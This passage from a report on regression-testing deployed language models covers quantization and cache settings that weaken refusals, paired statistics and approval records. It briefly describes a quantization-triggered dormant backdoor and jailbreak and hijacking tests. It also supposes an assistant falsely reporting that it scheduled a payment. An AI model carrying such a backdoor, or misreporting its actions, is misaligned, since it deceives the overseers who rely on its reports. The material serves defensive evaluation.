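| Compliant start supplied | **+6.2** | 0.0 | −1.6 |
| Jailbreak prompts | −2.3 | **−10.3** | +3.8 |

Only the two results in bold were statistically significant after Kaya corrected for the number of tests. Llama complied with 45.0% of 400 jailbreak prompts at full precision and 34.8% at 4 bits. Its refusal rate for harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak also rose by 5.7 percentage points, so the 4-bit copy was not better at recognising harm. In an accounts department, the same effect could mean more refusals of legitimate questions about fraud.

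The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift is uncertain. It was 6.2 points using the judge's labels and 19.4 using Kaya's own, with an uncertainty range of 6 to 33 for the latter. Kaya cut replies off at 128 tokens, and the judge often passed replies that had begun to comply before the cutoff.

### Does the size of the rounding error explain the change?

Any disturbance of the weights might alter refusals. To test this, Kaya made copies whose weights differed from the original's by as much as the 4-bit copy's did, but in other patterns. If W is a weight and E its rounding error, the 4-bit copy contains W + E. The controls were:

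- a mirror copy with W − E, in which the weight that had gone from 0.12 down to 0.10 would go up to 0.14;
- three copies that shuffled the errors among the weights of each group;
- three copies with random noise of matching size.

| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, compliant start | Llama 3.2 3B, jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| Real rounding error | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Shuffled and random errors, average of six | +0.4 | −1.1 |
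| Mirror of the real error | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The shift depends on both the pattern and the size of the quantization error. Shuffled and random errors of the same size produced an average shift close to zero, and reversing the real error reversed the sign of the estimated shift. Neither reversed-error result was significant by itself, but both differed clearly from the real copy's result. With the pattern fixed, scaling the real error up or down also scaled the shift.

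The evidence for Llama is weaker than the averages suggest. Its three shuffled copies shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real change, and there were only six controls.

A copy of Llama with only half the rounding error already complied 5.8 points less often. Its predictions of reference text barely changed, so checking perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, would probably have missed the shift. The number of bits was no better a guide, since Q4_K_M did not shift compliance in either model, while another 4-bit format that also takes 5 bits per weight in practice made Qwen2.5-3B comply more often.

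### Where the audits agree and disagree

Kadadekar and Kaya report conflicting results for Llama 3.2 3B. In Kadadekar's study, the AWQ and GPTQ copies refused 23 and 21 percentage points less often than the original, respectively. In Kaya's, the AWQ copy showed no clear shift, and the GPTQ copy complied with jailbreaks 5.2 points less often. The studies used different prompts, judges and conversion software, any of which could explain the conflict. A result for one AWQ file is therefore weak evidence about another.

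The two studies agree more closely on Q4_K_M, where neither found a change of more than 3 points in refusals or compliance. That makes it a sensible format to try first. But one of the six Q4_K_M copies failed Kadadekar's full set of checks, and Kaya tested only two copies. Both studies conclude that each copy needs its own safety test.

Other audits also give mixed results. *The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) evaluated about 322,000 responses from nine models. At 4 bits, the attack success rate stayed the same or fell for seven models, but rose from 18.5% to 36.0% for SmolLM3-3B, which was the weakest before quantization. Higher sampling temperatures made some models' decisions much less stable, but the effects of temperature and quantization generally didn't reinforce each other.

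The safest quantization method can differ between models. *Investigating the Impact of Quantization Methods on the Safety and Reliability* (Kharinaev, Moskvoretskii and colleagues, 2025) compared two 4-bit methods, AWQ and QUIK. For Llama 3.1 8B, QUIK kept the share of safe answers at 93%, while AWQ lowered it to 90%. For Mistral 7B, AWQ lowered the share from 85% to 83%, and QUIK lowered it to 76%.

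Quantization can also reduce safety more in some languages than in others. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (Al Hakim, Wicaksono and Koto, 2026) found that GPTQ barely changed Qwen2.5 7B's share of safe answers in English but cut it by 7 percentage points in Korean and 9 in Arabic. A company whose customers write in several languages should test the quantized copy in each of them.

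Some quantized copies appear less safe because they no longer produce coherent text. When Al Hakim and colleagues applied SmoothQuant, an 8-bit method, to Gemma 7B, the model produced only invalid or irrelevant text, which two automatic graders scored as a 100% attack success rate. In *Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026), a 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B appeared to fulfil 78% of unsafe requests, up from 57%, but 42% of its replies were repetitive nonsense. Testers should count incoherent replies separately, because the remedy for them is a different copy rather than a stronger filter.

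### Other savings that can weaken refusals

Quantizing the KV cache, the engine's working memory of the conversation so far, can make a model refuse fewer harmful requests even if its weights are unchanged. Companies have the most reason to do this for agents, whose long conversations take up more memory. Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, found that a 4-bit cache made Mistral 7B comply with 15% of the harmful requests it had previously refused, while its perplexity rose by only 3%.

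Even an 8-bit cache didn't always preserve refusals. Qwen2.5 7B lost 30% of its refusals with one of vLLM's two FP8 cache formats and 7% with the other, compared with 0.2% with a simulated 8-bit integer cache. Testers therefore need to use the same cache precision setting as the deployed model.

Mixture-of-experts models contain many subnetworks, called experts, and use only a few for each token. Engines such as vLLM and llama.cpp let operators reduce that number further with a one-line setting, which saves computation. *SafeStart* (Potraghloo, Shokoufa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine such models with about two thirds of their usual experts. Under one jailbreak, harmful compliance rose by 18.4 points in Qwen1.5-MoE and by 9.5 and 6.6 points in two others, although accuracy on general knowledge fell by less than 2 points. Two models became safer. Using the usual number of experts for the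 prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply removed most of the increase and kept most of the gain in speed.

### Large models and models trained at low precision

Kadadekar and Kaya both tested small models, and there is little evidence about large ones. The most relevant evidence comes from Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a mixture-of-experts model with 501 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active for each token.

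| Precision | Harmful requests refused or redirected | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 88.9% | 81.5% |
| FP8 | 89.7% | 81.6% |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 88.5% | 82.1% |

These small differences suggest that careful quantization of a large model can preserve its average refusal rate. But Reflection AI both made and tested the copies. The figures also average over kinds of harm and turns of conversation, so shifts in opposite directions could cancel out. They don't cover 4-bit copies that others make from the same weights.

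Size partly protects a model's refusals from cache quantization. Xu and colleagues found that the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while the 7-billion-parameter Mistral did not. With a 2-bit cache, however, Qwen2.5 72B lost 98% of its refusals and the mixture-of-experts model Mixtral lost 93%.

*Quantization-Aware Distillation for NVFP4 Inference Accuracy Recovery* (2026) reports that 4-bit copies of models with 253 and 671 billion parameters scored close to the originals on mathematics and science questions. Kadadekar's results show why these accuracy scores can't replace a refusal test.

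Some developers use low precision during training. In quantization-aware training, they train the model with rounded weights so that it loses less accuracy when it is quantized later. Al Hakim and colleagues conclude from earlier studies that this method tends to weaken safety, while results for rounding after training are mixed. In native low-precision training, the calculations that update the weights are rounded too, which makes training cheaper. If the developer's official release is already in 8 or 4 bits, that file is the right baseline, and converting it to 16 bits won't restore any detail.

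### Tool calls and long conversations

The audits provide little evidence about assistants that use tools. Kadadekar and Kaya both tested single replies, without tool calls. When Kaya raised the token limit from 128 to 384 for 150 prompts, the two shifts persisted, but a payments assistant handles far longer conversations. *Does quantization affect models’ performance on long-context tasks?* (2025) notes that earlier evaluations rarely used more than 2,000 tokens of input or 100 of output.

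Results suggest that short tests can understate the damage from quantization. In Agnihotri and colleagues' study, the 4-bit copy of Qwen3-1.7B lost at most about 5 points on questions where it only had to rank given answers. On programming tasks, where it had to write the answer, its score fell from 41% to 9%. Xu and colleagues tested conversations in which the user gradually built trust or changed the subject, and found that a 4-bit cache eliminated 75% of Qwen2.5 7B's refusals but none of Mistral 7B's. A company should therefore repeat its tool-call and hijacking tests on the quantized copy, with conversations as long as those it expects in use.

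### Comparing a copy with its original

A quick first step is to check whether the quantized file works at all. *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small GGUF models, says that unusable 2-bit files can ship without any warning, and recommends a test on 100 common words or a single perplexity check. These checks can catch a broken file but can't replace testing the model on the company's own task.

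For the safety comparison, the original and the copy should run on the same engine with the same template and settings. Otherwise testers can't separate the effect of quantization from differences between engines. Both need the same harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests, and an 8-bit copy shows how much churn to expect. Suppose 400 harmful requests give these invented results:

| Copy | Newly complies | Newly refuses | Churn | Net change |
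|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 12 | 10 | 5.5% | +0.5 points |
| 4-bit | 38 | 14 | 13% | +6 points |

The 8-bit copy switches from refusing to complying about as often as it switches the other way, while most of the 4-bit copy's changes are from refusing to complying. That is a reason to read the 4-bit copy's 38 new failures and try another format. If the original model is too large for the company's own hardware, the company can rent larger hardware for a day to run it and keep the answers as a baseline.

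A company that makes the quantized copy itself still needs this comparison, because Dong, Li and Guo showed that someone can build a model whose harmful behaviour stays dormant at full precision and becomes exploitable only after quantization.

Some quantization methods protect refusals, but they can lose much of the memory saving. Al Hakim and colleagues kept the 60% of weights most important for safety and fairness at 16 bits and stored the rest at 4, an average of about 11 bits per weight. Their quantized copy of Llama 3.1 8B gave safe answers to 66% of harmful requests in Korean, compared with 15% for the original. Because this is a large change from the original's behaviour, a company would also need to check whether the copy refuses harmless requests.

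Where memory allows, 8-bit weights are usually the simpler choice. None of Kaya's 8-bit copies shifted significantly after correction, and Al Hakim and colleagues found that two 8-bit methods, FP8 and LLM.int8(), stayed closest to the original. For a model with 70 billion weights, 8-bit storage takes about 74 gigabytes at 8.5 bits per weight, compared with 39 gigabytes for the 4-bit copy.

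## How many tests are enough, and what counts as a regression?

A regression is the loss of a behaviour that an earlier or reference configuration had. To look for one, testers run the same cases on the current configuration (the baseline) and its proposed replacement (the candidate), then compare the results. Some results will differ even if the candidate is just as good, so testers have to decide in advance how large a drop matters and use enough cases to detect it.

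### Checking outcomes instead of text

Ordinary software tests often compare a program's output with a stored copy of the expected output. This doesn't work for language models, because sampling and rounding change the wording of correct answers. "Invoice 4471 matches its order" and "Yes, the invoice agrees with the purchase order" are both right, but if two replies differ in a single digit, at least one may be wrong. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) compares the problem to flaky tests, which pass on one run and fail on the next without any change to the software.

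A better method is to keep a frozen set of cases, each with a check on its outcome. For the payments assistant, a check might test whether the right supplier received the right amount once, or whether the assistant asked for a missing date instead of inventing one. Frozen means that both configurations get the same messages, tool data and checks. If testers correct a reference answer, they have to grade both configurations again. If an LLM judge grades the replies, the same version has to grade both configurations.

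### Choosing the cases

Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a small test set that covers the core tasks and past failures, including attacks that succeeded in red-teaming. A company should also add cases for rare but expensive events. If a supplier's bank account changes on one invoice in 1,000, a random sample of 1,000 invoices has a 37% chance of containing no such change, so testers have to write these cases themselves.

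The company should keep the results for each group separate. If 15% of the test cases involve a changed bank account, the overall pass rate no longer estimates how well the assistant does on an ordinary day. To estimate that, the company needs a group of cases drawn at random from its recent work.

Some test cases should stay hidden from the people who edit the prompts. An engineer who can see which cases fail will adjust the prompt until they pass, and the score will rise by more than the assistant improves. NIST applies the same principle in a programme that tests models on data they have not seen, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. A company could set aside a fifth of its cases and run them only when deciding whether to adopt a candidate.

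Hidden cases also become less useful over time, because every decision based on them reveals something about them and because the company's work changes. Abbas and colleagues recommend testing each update on both a persistent set and a fresh one. Testers have to run new cases on the baseline too, or they will have nothing to compare the candidate with. Retired hidden cases can move to the visible set.

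### A paired comparison

Suppose the baseline passes 900 of 1,000 cases and the candidate passes 880:

| | Candidate passes | Candidate fails |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline passes | 860 | 40 |
| Baseline fails | 20 | 80 |

If the two pass rates came from separate sets of 1,000 cases, the difference of 2 percentage points would have a standard error of 1.4 points. Dividing the difference by its standard error would give a z of about 1.4. Two equally good configurations would differ by at least 2 points about 15% of the time. This probability, the p-value, would be weak evidence of a regression.

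But both configurations ran the same cases, and the 940 on which they agree don't help to show which is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, uses only the 40 new failures and 20 new passes:

chi-square = (new failures − new passes)² / (new failures + new passes) = 20² / 60 = 6.67

The p-value is now about 0.01, which is good evidence that the candidate is worse. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026), a study from Amazon, recommends an exact version of the test that checks only for losses. Its p-value is the probability of getting at least 40 heads in 60 tosses of a fair coin, which is about 0.7%. A company can use this version if it decides beforehand not to test for improvements.

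A p-value doesn't show whether the drop is large enough to matter. For that, testers calculate a 95% interval for the change:

standard error = √(new failures + new passes − (new failures − new passes)² / cases) / cases = √59.6 / 1,000, or 0.77 points

The interval is −2 ± 1.96 × 0.77, or about −3.5 to −0.5 points. The company compares it with a non-inferiority margin, the largest drop it is willing to accept. The largest drop in the interval is about 3.5 points, so the candidate meets a margin of 4 points but fails a margin of 1 point.

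The margin should be based on the cost of errors. If the assistant handles 1,000 invoices a month and each extra error costs $50, each one-point drop in accuracy costs $500 a month. A new engine that saves $1,500 a month therefore justifies a drop of at most 3 points, and this candidate fails that margin too. Savings don't justify more payments to a fraudster's account, so those errors need a separate limit.

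A small test can miss the same regression. With 100 cases, 4 new failures and 2 new passes, the drop is still 2 points, but the interval runs from −6.8 to +2.8. The difference is not significant, yet the candidate fails even the 4-point margin because the interval includes drops larger than 4 points. Finding no significant difference is therefore not a sufficient reason to approve an update.

For this reason, *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts: pass, fail and inconclusive. With a 1-point margin, the larger test is inconclusive because the true drop could be anywhere from 0.5 to 3.5 points. The company can run more cases or keep the baseline.

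### Why one changed answer proves little

In the example, 60 of 1,000 results changed, so churn is 6%. Some churn is normal. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama 3.1 8B on about 25,000 benchmark questions and compared each change with the original 16-bit set-up:

| Change | Churn | Change in accuracy | p (losses only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, the same command again | 1.3% | 0.0 points | 0.63 |
| Another type of GPU | 2.7% | +0.1 | 0.92 |
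| 8-bit copy (FP8) | 8.7% | 0.0 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache (FP8) | 9.0% | −0.8 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit copy | 12.6% | −1.7 | Below 0.00001 |

At the churn in the first row, 13 of 1,000 results would change even with no change to the setup, so a single new failure is weak evidence of a regression. The 8-bit copy and the 8-bit cache had almost the same churn, but only the cache made the model measurably worse. A rule that rejects any candidate with more than 5% churn would have rejected both. It would also have accepted an 8-bit cache for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, which had 4.2% churn but a small, statistically significant accuracy loss of 0.3 points.

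Churn is still useful for deciding which transcripts to read. If one of the new failures is a payment to the wrong supplier, testers should investigate it whatever the overall result. They can run that case another 20 times on each configuration. If the baseline passes all 20 and the candidate fails 6, chance is an unlikely explanation (p is about 0.02).

Very large changes are usually caused by something simple, such as a software bug, rather than by a weaker model. In the same study, a 4-bit copy of the 70-billion-parameter model fell from 57% to 18% when run in vLLM. The drop was much smaller in another engine, so the researchers concluded that vLLM probably had a bug.

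### How many cases are enough?

The answer depends on whether the company wants to rule out a failure or detect a change.

If 300 independent cases produce no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 1%, because a system that fails 1% of the time would pass all 300 about 5% of the time. As a rule of thumb, when no case fails, the upper limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of cases, so ruling out a rate of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases. The rule holds for cases drawn at random from ordinary work. It doesn't apply to attacks, because an attacker chooses cases that are likely to work.

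For a paired comparison, the number of cases depends on churn as well as on the drop. The power formula that Kübler and colleagues give leads to this approximation:

pairs needed = 7.85 × churn / drop²

The factor of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting the drop in a two-sided test at the usual 5% significance level. With 10% churn, detecting a drop of 2 points takes 7.85 × 0.10 / 0.02², or roughly 2,000 pairs. A drop of 1 point takes almost 8,000 pairs, and a drop of 5 points only about 310. Higher churn requires more pairs because it adds noise. If the candidate in the example had 110 new failures and 90 new passes, the drop would still be 2 points, but p would rise from 0.01 to 0.16.

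Small test sets can miss moderate regressions. *Quantization Thresholds Replicate, Failure Modes Do Not* (2026) tested quantized models on 67 tool-use cases in Polish. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the 3-bit copy failed 7 cases that the 8-bit copy had passed and passed 8 that it had failed. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the 95% interval for the change in pass rate runs from about −10 to +13 percentage points, so the test can't rule out a drop of 10 points. The 67 cases were enough to show that the 2-bit copy was worse, since it failed 21 cases that the 8-bit copy had passed and gained only one.

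Kübler and colleagues suggest removing cases that are unlikely to change. They ran a model ten times on each of 12,032 questions at a temperature of 0.3, and the score never varied on 5,604 of them. Dropping those questions almost halved the test and kept 86% of the changes caused by a 4-bit copy. This works well for shortening a benchmark but poorly for choosing a company's safety cases. The assistant should reject a forged invoice every time, so a new failure would matter even in a case that has never failed before.

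Agents are more expensive to test. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario. At $5 to $15 per run, testing 50 scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000. The 100-run figure applies when the baseline is already known to pass 90% of the time. If the company has to measure the baseline too, it needs about 200 runs of each configuration.

A sequential test can reduce the number of runs needed. After each run, it compares how likely the results would be with and without a regression, and it stops when the ratio crosses a limit set in advance. Bhardwaj reports a 78% reduction in runs. The experiments covered five models and three scenarios, but their 7,605 runs cost $227 in total, so they don't show how well the method works on long, expensive tasks. Repeatedly checking an ordinary p-value as results come in is not a valid substitute,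 because five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false alarm to about 14%.

### Repeated runs and related cases

Testers often run each case once on each configuration. McNemar's test is still valid for the average result if chance affects each case independently. But according to *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* (2026), the test doesn't measure how much a second run would differ. A problem such as a badly configured server may also affect many cases in one run. Running the baseline twice helps estimate how much results vary between runs. If the two baseline runs differ on 5% of cases and the candidate differs from the baseline on 6%, most of the candidate's differences are probably noise.

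Repeats show how consistent the assistant is, but they don't replace new cases. Two hundred invoices tested in five wordings each give 1,000 results, but if the assistant misreads an invoice in one wording, it will often misread it in the others. A standard correction is:

effective number of cases = results / (1 + (results per invoice − 1) × correlation)

With a correlation of 0.5, the 1,000 results are worth about 333 independent ones. The same correction applies to several invoices from one supplier.

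A simple remedy is to count by group. *Do Language Models Still Need the Compiler?* (2026) compared 500 pairs of runs for each model from only 100 tasks, so it also reports how many tasks gained and how many lost. A company can similarly count suppliers. If all 40 new failures in the worked example came from two suppliers, they would strongly suggest a particular fault but would be weak evidence of a general decline. For more complicated data, NIST recommends mixed models, which estimate the difficulty of each item separately from other sources of variation. NIST tested this approach on results from 22 language models.

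### Results by slice

A model can get worse at one kind of work without a clear drop in its overall pass rate, so testers also compare results on slices of the test set, such as invoices in foreign currencies, scanned documents or requests in German. But comparing many slices produces false alarms. With 20 independent slices and no real change, the chance that at least one shows p below 0.05 is 64%.

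Holm's method corrects for this. Testers sort the p-values and compare the smallest with 0.05 / 20, the next with 0.05 / 19, and so on, stopping at the first that is too large. Suppose the candidate has 12 new failures and 2 new passes among 50 invoices in foreign currencies. The exact p-value is 0.013, which would be significant in a single test but is above the limit of 0.0025. The testers should still follow up by collecting a few hundred new invoices of that kind and running both configurations on them. The new test involves only one comparison, so it needs no correction.

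Kübler and colleagues also describe ways to combine results from several tasks into one decision. Adding up the new failures and new passes across tasks works best when a loss is spread evenly. When a single task has got worse, it works best to test only the largest drop and correct for having picked it because it was the largest.

### CASPER: choosing slices automatically

In *CASPER*, Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026) built a system that forms slices from a model's behaviour and predicts which of them an update has damaged. They used a simple coding agent's logs from the 500 software bugs in SWE-bench Verified to calculate ten signals, such as the share of steps the agent spent on testing and how often it returned to the same file. A search algorithm then grouped the bugs into slices of 5 to 19 with similar signals and mostly the same result, pass or fail.

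They studied four changes:

| Change | Bugs fixed, before → after | Slices that got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Devstral Small 2 to Kimi K2 Thinking | 56.4% → 63.4% | 13 of 52 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5 | 71.4% → 76.8% | 7 of 52 |
| Clearer rules for submitting work | 56.4% → 50.6% | 28 of 52 |
| New format for commands | 37.8% → 62.4% | 12 of 60 |

Even the change that raised the score by almost 25 points made a fifth of the slices worse. But these counts probably overstate the damage. Muse and colleagues counted a slice as worse if it had even one more failure, and in a slice of five, ordinary churn can easily cause that. They also built the slices from the baseline's results. A slice in which the baseline passed everything can only stay the same or get worse, so some slices would probably "regress" even if they reran the same version.

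To find the damaged slices, CASPER runs one to four bugs from each slice on the new version and ranks the slices by estimated damage. The researchers scored the ranking by the area under a curve showing how quickly someone working down the list would find the slices that had got worse. CASPER's area was 7.7% to 49.5% larger than that of a random order.

The random order, however, used no test runs, while CASPER, with four bugs in each of 52 slices, had already run 208 of the 500 bugs. The researchers also reported the best of 12 versions of CASPER for each change, and balanced the data so that half the slices had got worse. CASPER needs results from earlier updates to learn from, and nobody has shown that it works outside software repair. Most companies would do better to define slices by hand before they see any results, and to run every case.

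### When to test again

Any change to the configuration can cause a regression, but some changes need more testing than others. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RTP-LLM*, describe how Alibaba selects tests for its inference engine according to which models, number formats and hardware layouts use the changed component. A company can follow the same principle with three tiers:

| Tier | Contents | Time |
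|---|---|---|
| Smoke test | About 40 cases, including each kind of tool call, one long conversation and several payments that must fail | Minutes |
| Standard run | About 2,000 paired cases, with results by slice | About an hour |
| Full run | The standard run with repeats, plus red-teaming, hijacking, calibration and production load | A day or more |

The hour is based on 20 seconds per case, with the server handling 16 cases at a time. At that rate, each configuration takes 42 minutes if the company hasn't kept the baseline's results. A smoke test of 40 cases has a 98% chance of catching a fault that breaks one request in ten, but only a 33% chance if the fault breaks one in a hundred. A test that size would probably have missed Anthropic's routing fault, which at first affected 0.8% of requests.

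Every change starts with the smoke test. If the candidate passes, the next step depends on what changed:

| Change | Next step |
|---|---|
| Weights, including a new quantized copy or further training | Full run |
| Inference engine, its settings or drivers | Full run for a new version; standard run for a small patch |
| Hardware | Standard run, plus the tests under production load |
| Chat template or parser | Standard run, with extra conversations that already contain tool calls |
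| System prompt | Standard run, plus the harmful and harmless requests |
| Tool, schema or tool description | Standard run, plus hijacking tests if the tool reads outside data or moves money |
| Retrieved documents, such as a new payment policy | Cases that depend on those documents, with updated reference answers |

Updates to the document collection are easy to overlook because the software stays the same. Zhou includes major updates among the triggers for retesting, along with new models, new prompts and changes to how the system ranks documents. If the approval limit rises from €5,000 to €10,000, some of the old reference answers become wrong, and an assistant that still matches them has failed to use the new policy.

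### Proposals and practice in 2026

Zhou's framework uses a frozen test suite and matches the amount of testing to the size of the change. This is a sensible design for regulated software such as clinical research systems, but there is little evidence for it. Zhou applied the framework to one assistant without reporting how many regressions it caught or missed, and acknowledges that nobody has yet evaluated it across several organisations.

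*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes production contracts, which set a measurable requirement for each kind of risk. In the paper's example, database code has to pass more than 95% of its tests, every JSON output has to be valid, and no generated code may contain a security violation. An update that breaks any requirement goes to review, even if the average score has improved. This prevents a gain in one area from hiding a loss in another. However, a finite test can't prove that violations never happen.

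Chishti and colleagues tried the idea on seven Claude models with 25 prompts, running each prompt three to five times by hand. They found several differences in format between models. One database function from Claude Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, which they suggest was due to an unannounced change by the provider. With so few runs, ordinary variation is at least as likely an explanation. They say they chose their thresholds by intuition, so a company should copy the structure but set its own thresholds.

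In *PRISM*, Chaitanya and Gundakaram (2026) report that their company, Yellow.ai, reran test conversations for 35 deployed customer-service agents every day for three weeks, with 12 to 147 tests for each agent. Of the 735 daily runs, 728 had no failures. The other seven led to automatic repairs of the prompt within 24 hours.

The researchers call this 99% production reliability, but it is the share of test runs without a failure, not the share of customers who got correct service. GPT-4.1 played the agents and judged the results, the tools returned prepared answers, and there was no independent record of regressions that the tests had missed. Some of the seven failures may have been chance. With 52 tests per agent on average, the three weeks included about 38,000 tests, so even a very small random failure rate would produce a few failures. A company that copies the daily reruns should repeat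 a failed test several times before it edits a prompt, then check the new prompt on hidden cases. Daily reruns are most useful to customers of a hosting provider, who may not hear about changes.

Alibaba operates at by far the largest scale, with an engine that serves about 100 models to more than 6,000 business units. A new version must match reference outputs within set tolerances and pass tests of speed and memory handling. It then receives a small share of real traffic while engineers compare its errors and abnormal outputs with those of the old version, and they can switch back if it does worse. The system also checks that every planned comparison ran. Smaller companies should copy this step, because a test that crashed or had no baseline can otherwise look like one that passed.

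Guo and colleagues report that the error rate of one Alibaba service fell over about 80 days of frequent updates and stayed below 0.01% on nearly all of the later days. The rate counts only requests that failed, for example because a connection broke or memory ran out, so a fluent but wrong reply would count as a success. This is good evidence that a company can update an engine often and keep it running, but the paper doesn't report how many regressions the tests caught or whether answer quality declined.

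## Who decides on adoption, and what do rules and standards require?

Once testing ends, somebody has to decide whether the company will use the model. The results can lead to four decisions:

| Decision | When it fits | Payments assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | The model meets every limit on severe failures, and its ordinary errors cost less than it saves | It matches invoices and prepares payments as planned |
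| Adopt with narrower permissions | It fails a limit only because of an action that the company can do without | It matches invoices, but clerks schedule every payment |
| Repair and retest | The failure has a cause that the company can fix | A faulty parser loses tool calls |
| Reject | No affordable repair or restriction would bring it within the limits | It still misreads one amount in ten after repairs |

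An inconclusive result should not count as a pass. The company can run more cases, or withhold the permission in question until it has.

Narrowing the permissions creates a new configuration. Without a payment tool, the assistant can't make a wrong payment, but it may still tell a clerk that it has scheduled a payment. Testers therefore need to rerun the tool tests after removing the tool.

A repaired model can also pass by luck. If a still-faulty model has a 20% chance of passing each retest, it has a 49% chance of passing at least one of three. The company should retest on new cases and decide in advance how many rounds of repair it will pay for.

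### Why not use one average score?

Suppose a company gets these invented results for two models:

| Share of cases passed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests refused | 99% | 94% |
| Rewordings answered correctly | 97% | 92% |
| High-confidence matches that are right | 98% | 95% |
| Correct tool calls | 98% | 95% |
| Hijacking attempts resisted | 85% | 99% |
| Average | 95.4% | 95.0% |

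Model A has the higher average, but attackers hijack it in 15% of cases, compared with 1% for Model B. The average gives equal weight to handling rewordings and resisting hijacking. Different weights could change which model scores higher, but in any weighted average, enough good answers can still offset hijackings in which money is stolen.

Zhou recommends a separate test objective for each of six risks: factual errors, harmful or out-of-scope advice, privacy and security, bias, instability after changes, and misuse. For example, the payments assistant shouldn't show one supplier's prices to another, or query invoices from foreign suppliers more often without good reason. Researchers at Princeton University similarly argued in comments to NIST that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient, and that evaluators should treat reliability as a separate objective.

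### Hard limits and ordinary costs

A failure needs a hard limit if it would do great damage or be difficult to reverse. A clerk can correct a misfiled email in a minute, but the company may never recover money sent to a fraudster. How advanced the model is matters less. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks in the United States, gives its examiners the example of a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions, which could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts.

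For the payments assistant, one hard limit might be that no test ends in a payment to an unapproved account. A single failure would then block approval, whatever the other scores. But even if the assistant passes 300 tests, its true failure rate could still be about 1%, which is too high for a loss this severe. The payment system should therefore also reject unapproved accounts.

Among models that meet the hard limits, the company can compare ordinary errors by cost. Suppose an undetected error costs $50, an unnecessary query costs $2 of a clerk's time, and the company processes 1,000 invoices a month:

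| Monthly cost | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected errors | 12 × $50 = $600 | 5 × $50 = $250 |
| Unnecessary queries | 60 × $2 = $120 | 200 × $2 = $400 |
| Computing | $300 | $500 |
| Total | $1,020 | $1,150 |

Model C makes more than twice as many errors as Model D but costs $130 less. If an error cost more than about $69, Model D would be cheaper, so the company should check its estimate of $50 per error before choosing.

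### What the approval record contains

The decision needs a written record that somebody who wasn't involved can follow. An entry for the payments assistant might look like this:

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Permitted use | Match invoices from approved suppliers and prepare payments up to €5,000; no changes to supplier accounts |
| Configuration | Configuration record 14, with all file hashes |
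| Tests | Payment tests 3.2 and hijacking tests 1.4, with the judge's version, the dates and the location of the transcripts |
| Failures found | 9 wrong amounts in 1,000 invoices; 2 of 100 hijacking cases put a false statement in a reply |
| Exceptions | Scanned German invoices missed the accuracy limit by 2 points; clerks check all of them until March 31 |
| Remaining risk | Accepted by the head of accounts, by name, with the date |
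| End of approval | June 30, 2027, or the next change that calls for a full run, whichever comes first |

The record should include the permitted use because a test result covers only the work the testers had in mind. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the OCC's framework, suggests similar details, including who may use the system, which data it can access and when a person has to review or suspend it.

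When a company allows an exception, it should record the reason, the interim safeguards and the end date, because an exception without an end date permanently lowers the standard.

The person who accepts the remaining risk should be responsible for the budget that would bear the loss. Insurance may not cover that loss. An opinion article in American Banker cites a report by the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re and MIT that found significant gaps in how standard policies cover losses involving generative AI.

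Approval should expire even if nobody changes the model or its configuration, because attackers find new methods and the company takes on new suppliers.

### Who should run the tests?

People who want to launch a model have reasons to choose easy test cases and excuse borderline failures, often without noticing. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework therefore recommends involving independent assessors or internal experts who weren't front-line developers of the system.

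Reviewers need competence and influence as well as independence. US bank guidance from 2011, which regulators replaced this year, said that effective challenge of a model depends on incentives, competence and influence. For example, an outside security tester has the right incentives but may know little about the business, and an accounts clerk who knows the business well may have no power to delay a launch that the finance director wants.

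Separate testers can also be too cautious, because they may get the blame for an incident but little credit for a useful assistant. One solution is for the testers to report whether the model meets the limits and the head of accounts to decide whether to use it. If the head of accounts approves a model that failed a limit, the record lists that as an exception. A company too small for a testing team can have someone from another department choose the hidden cases and grade the results without knowing which model produced them.

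### NIST's guidance is voluntary

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) is the broadest of the official US documents. It recommends that organisations test AI systems under conditions similar to deployment, document the remaining risks and decide whether to go ahead with deployment. NIST is revising it, but version 1.0 is still the published text. Companies can use it without certification, and it sets no pass marks.

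NIST AI 800-2, a draft on automated benchmark evaluations, is more practical. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the draft in January 2026 and lists companies that deploy AI among its main readers. The draft covers setting objectives, choosing benchmarks, running the tests, and analysing and reporting the results. Comments closed on March 31, and no final version appears to have been published by early December.

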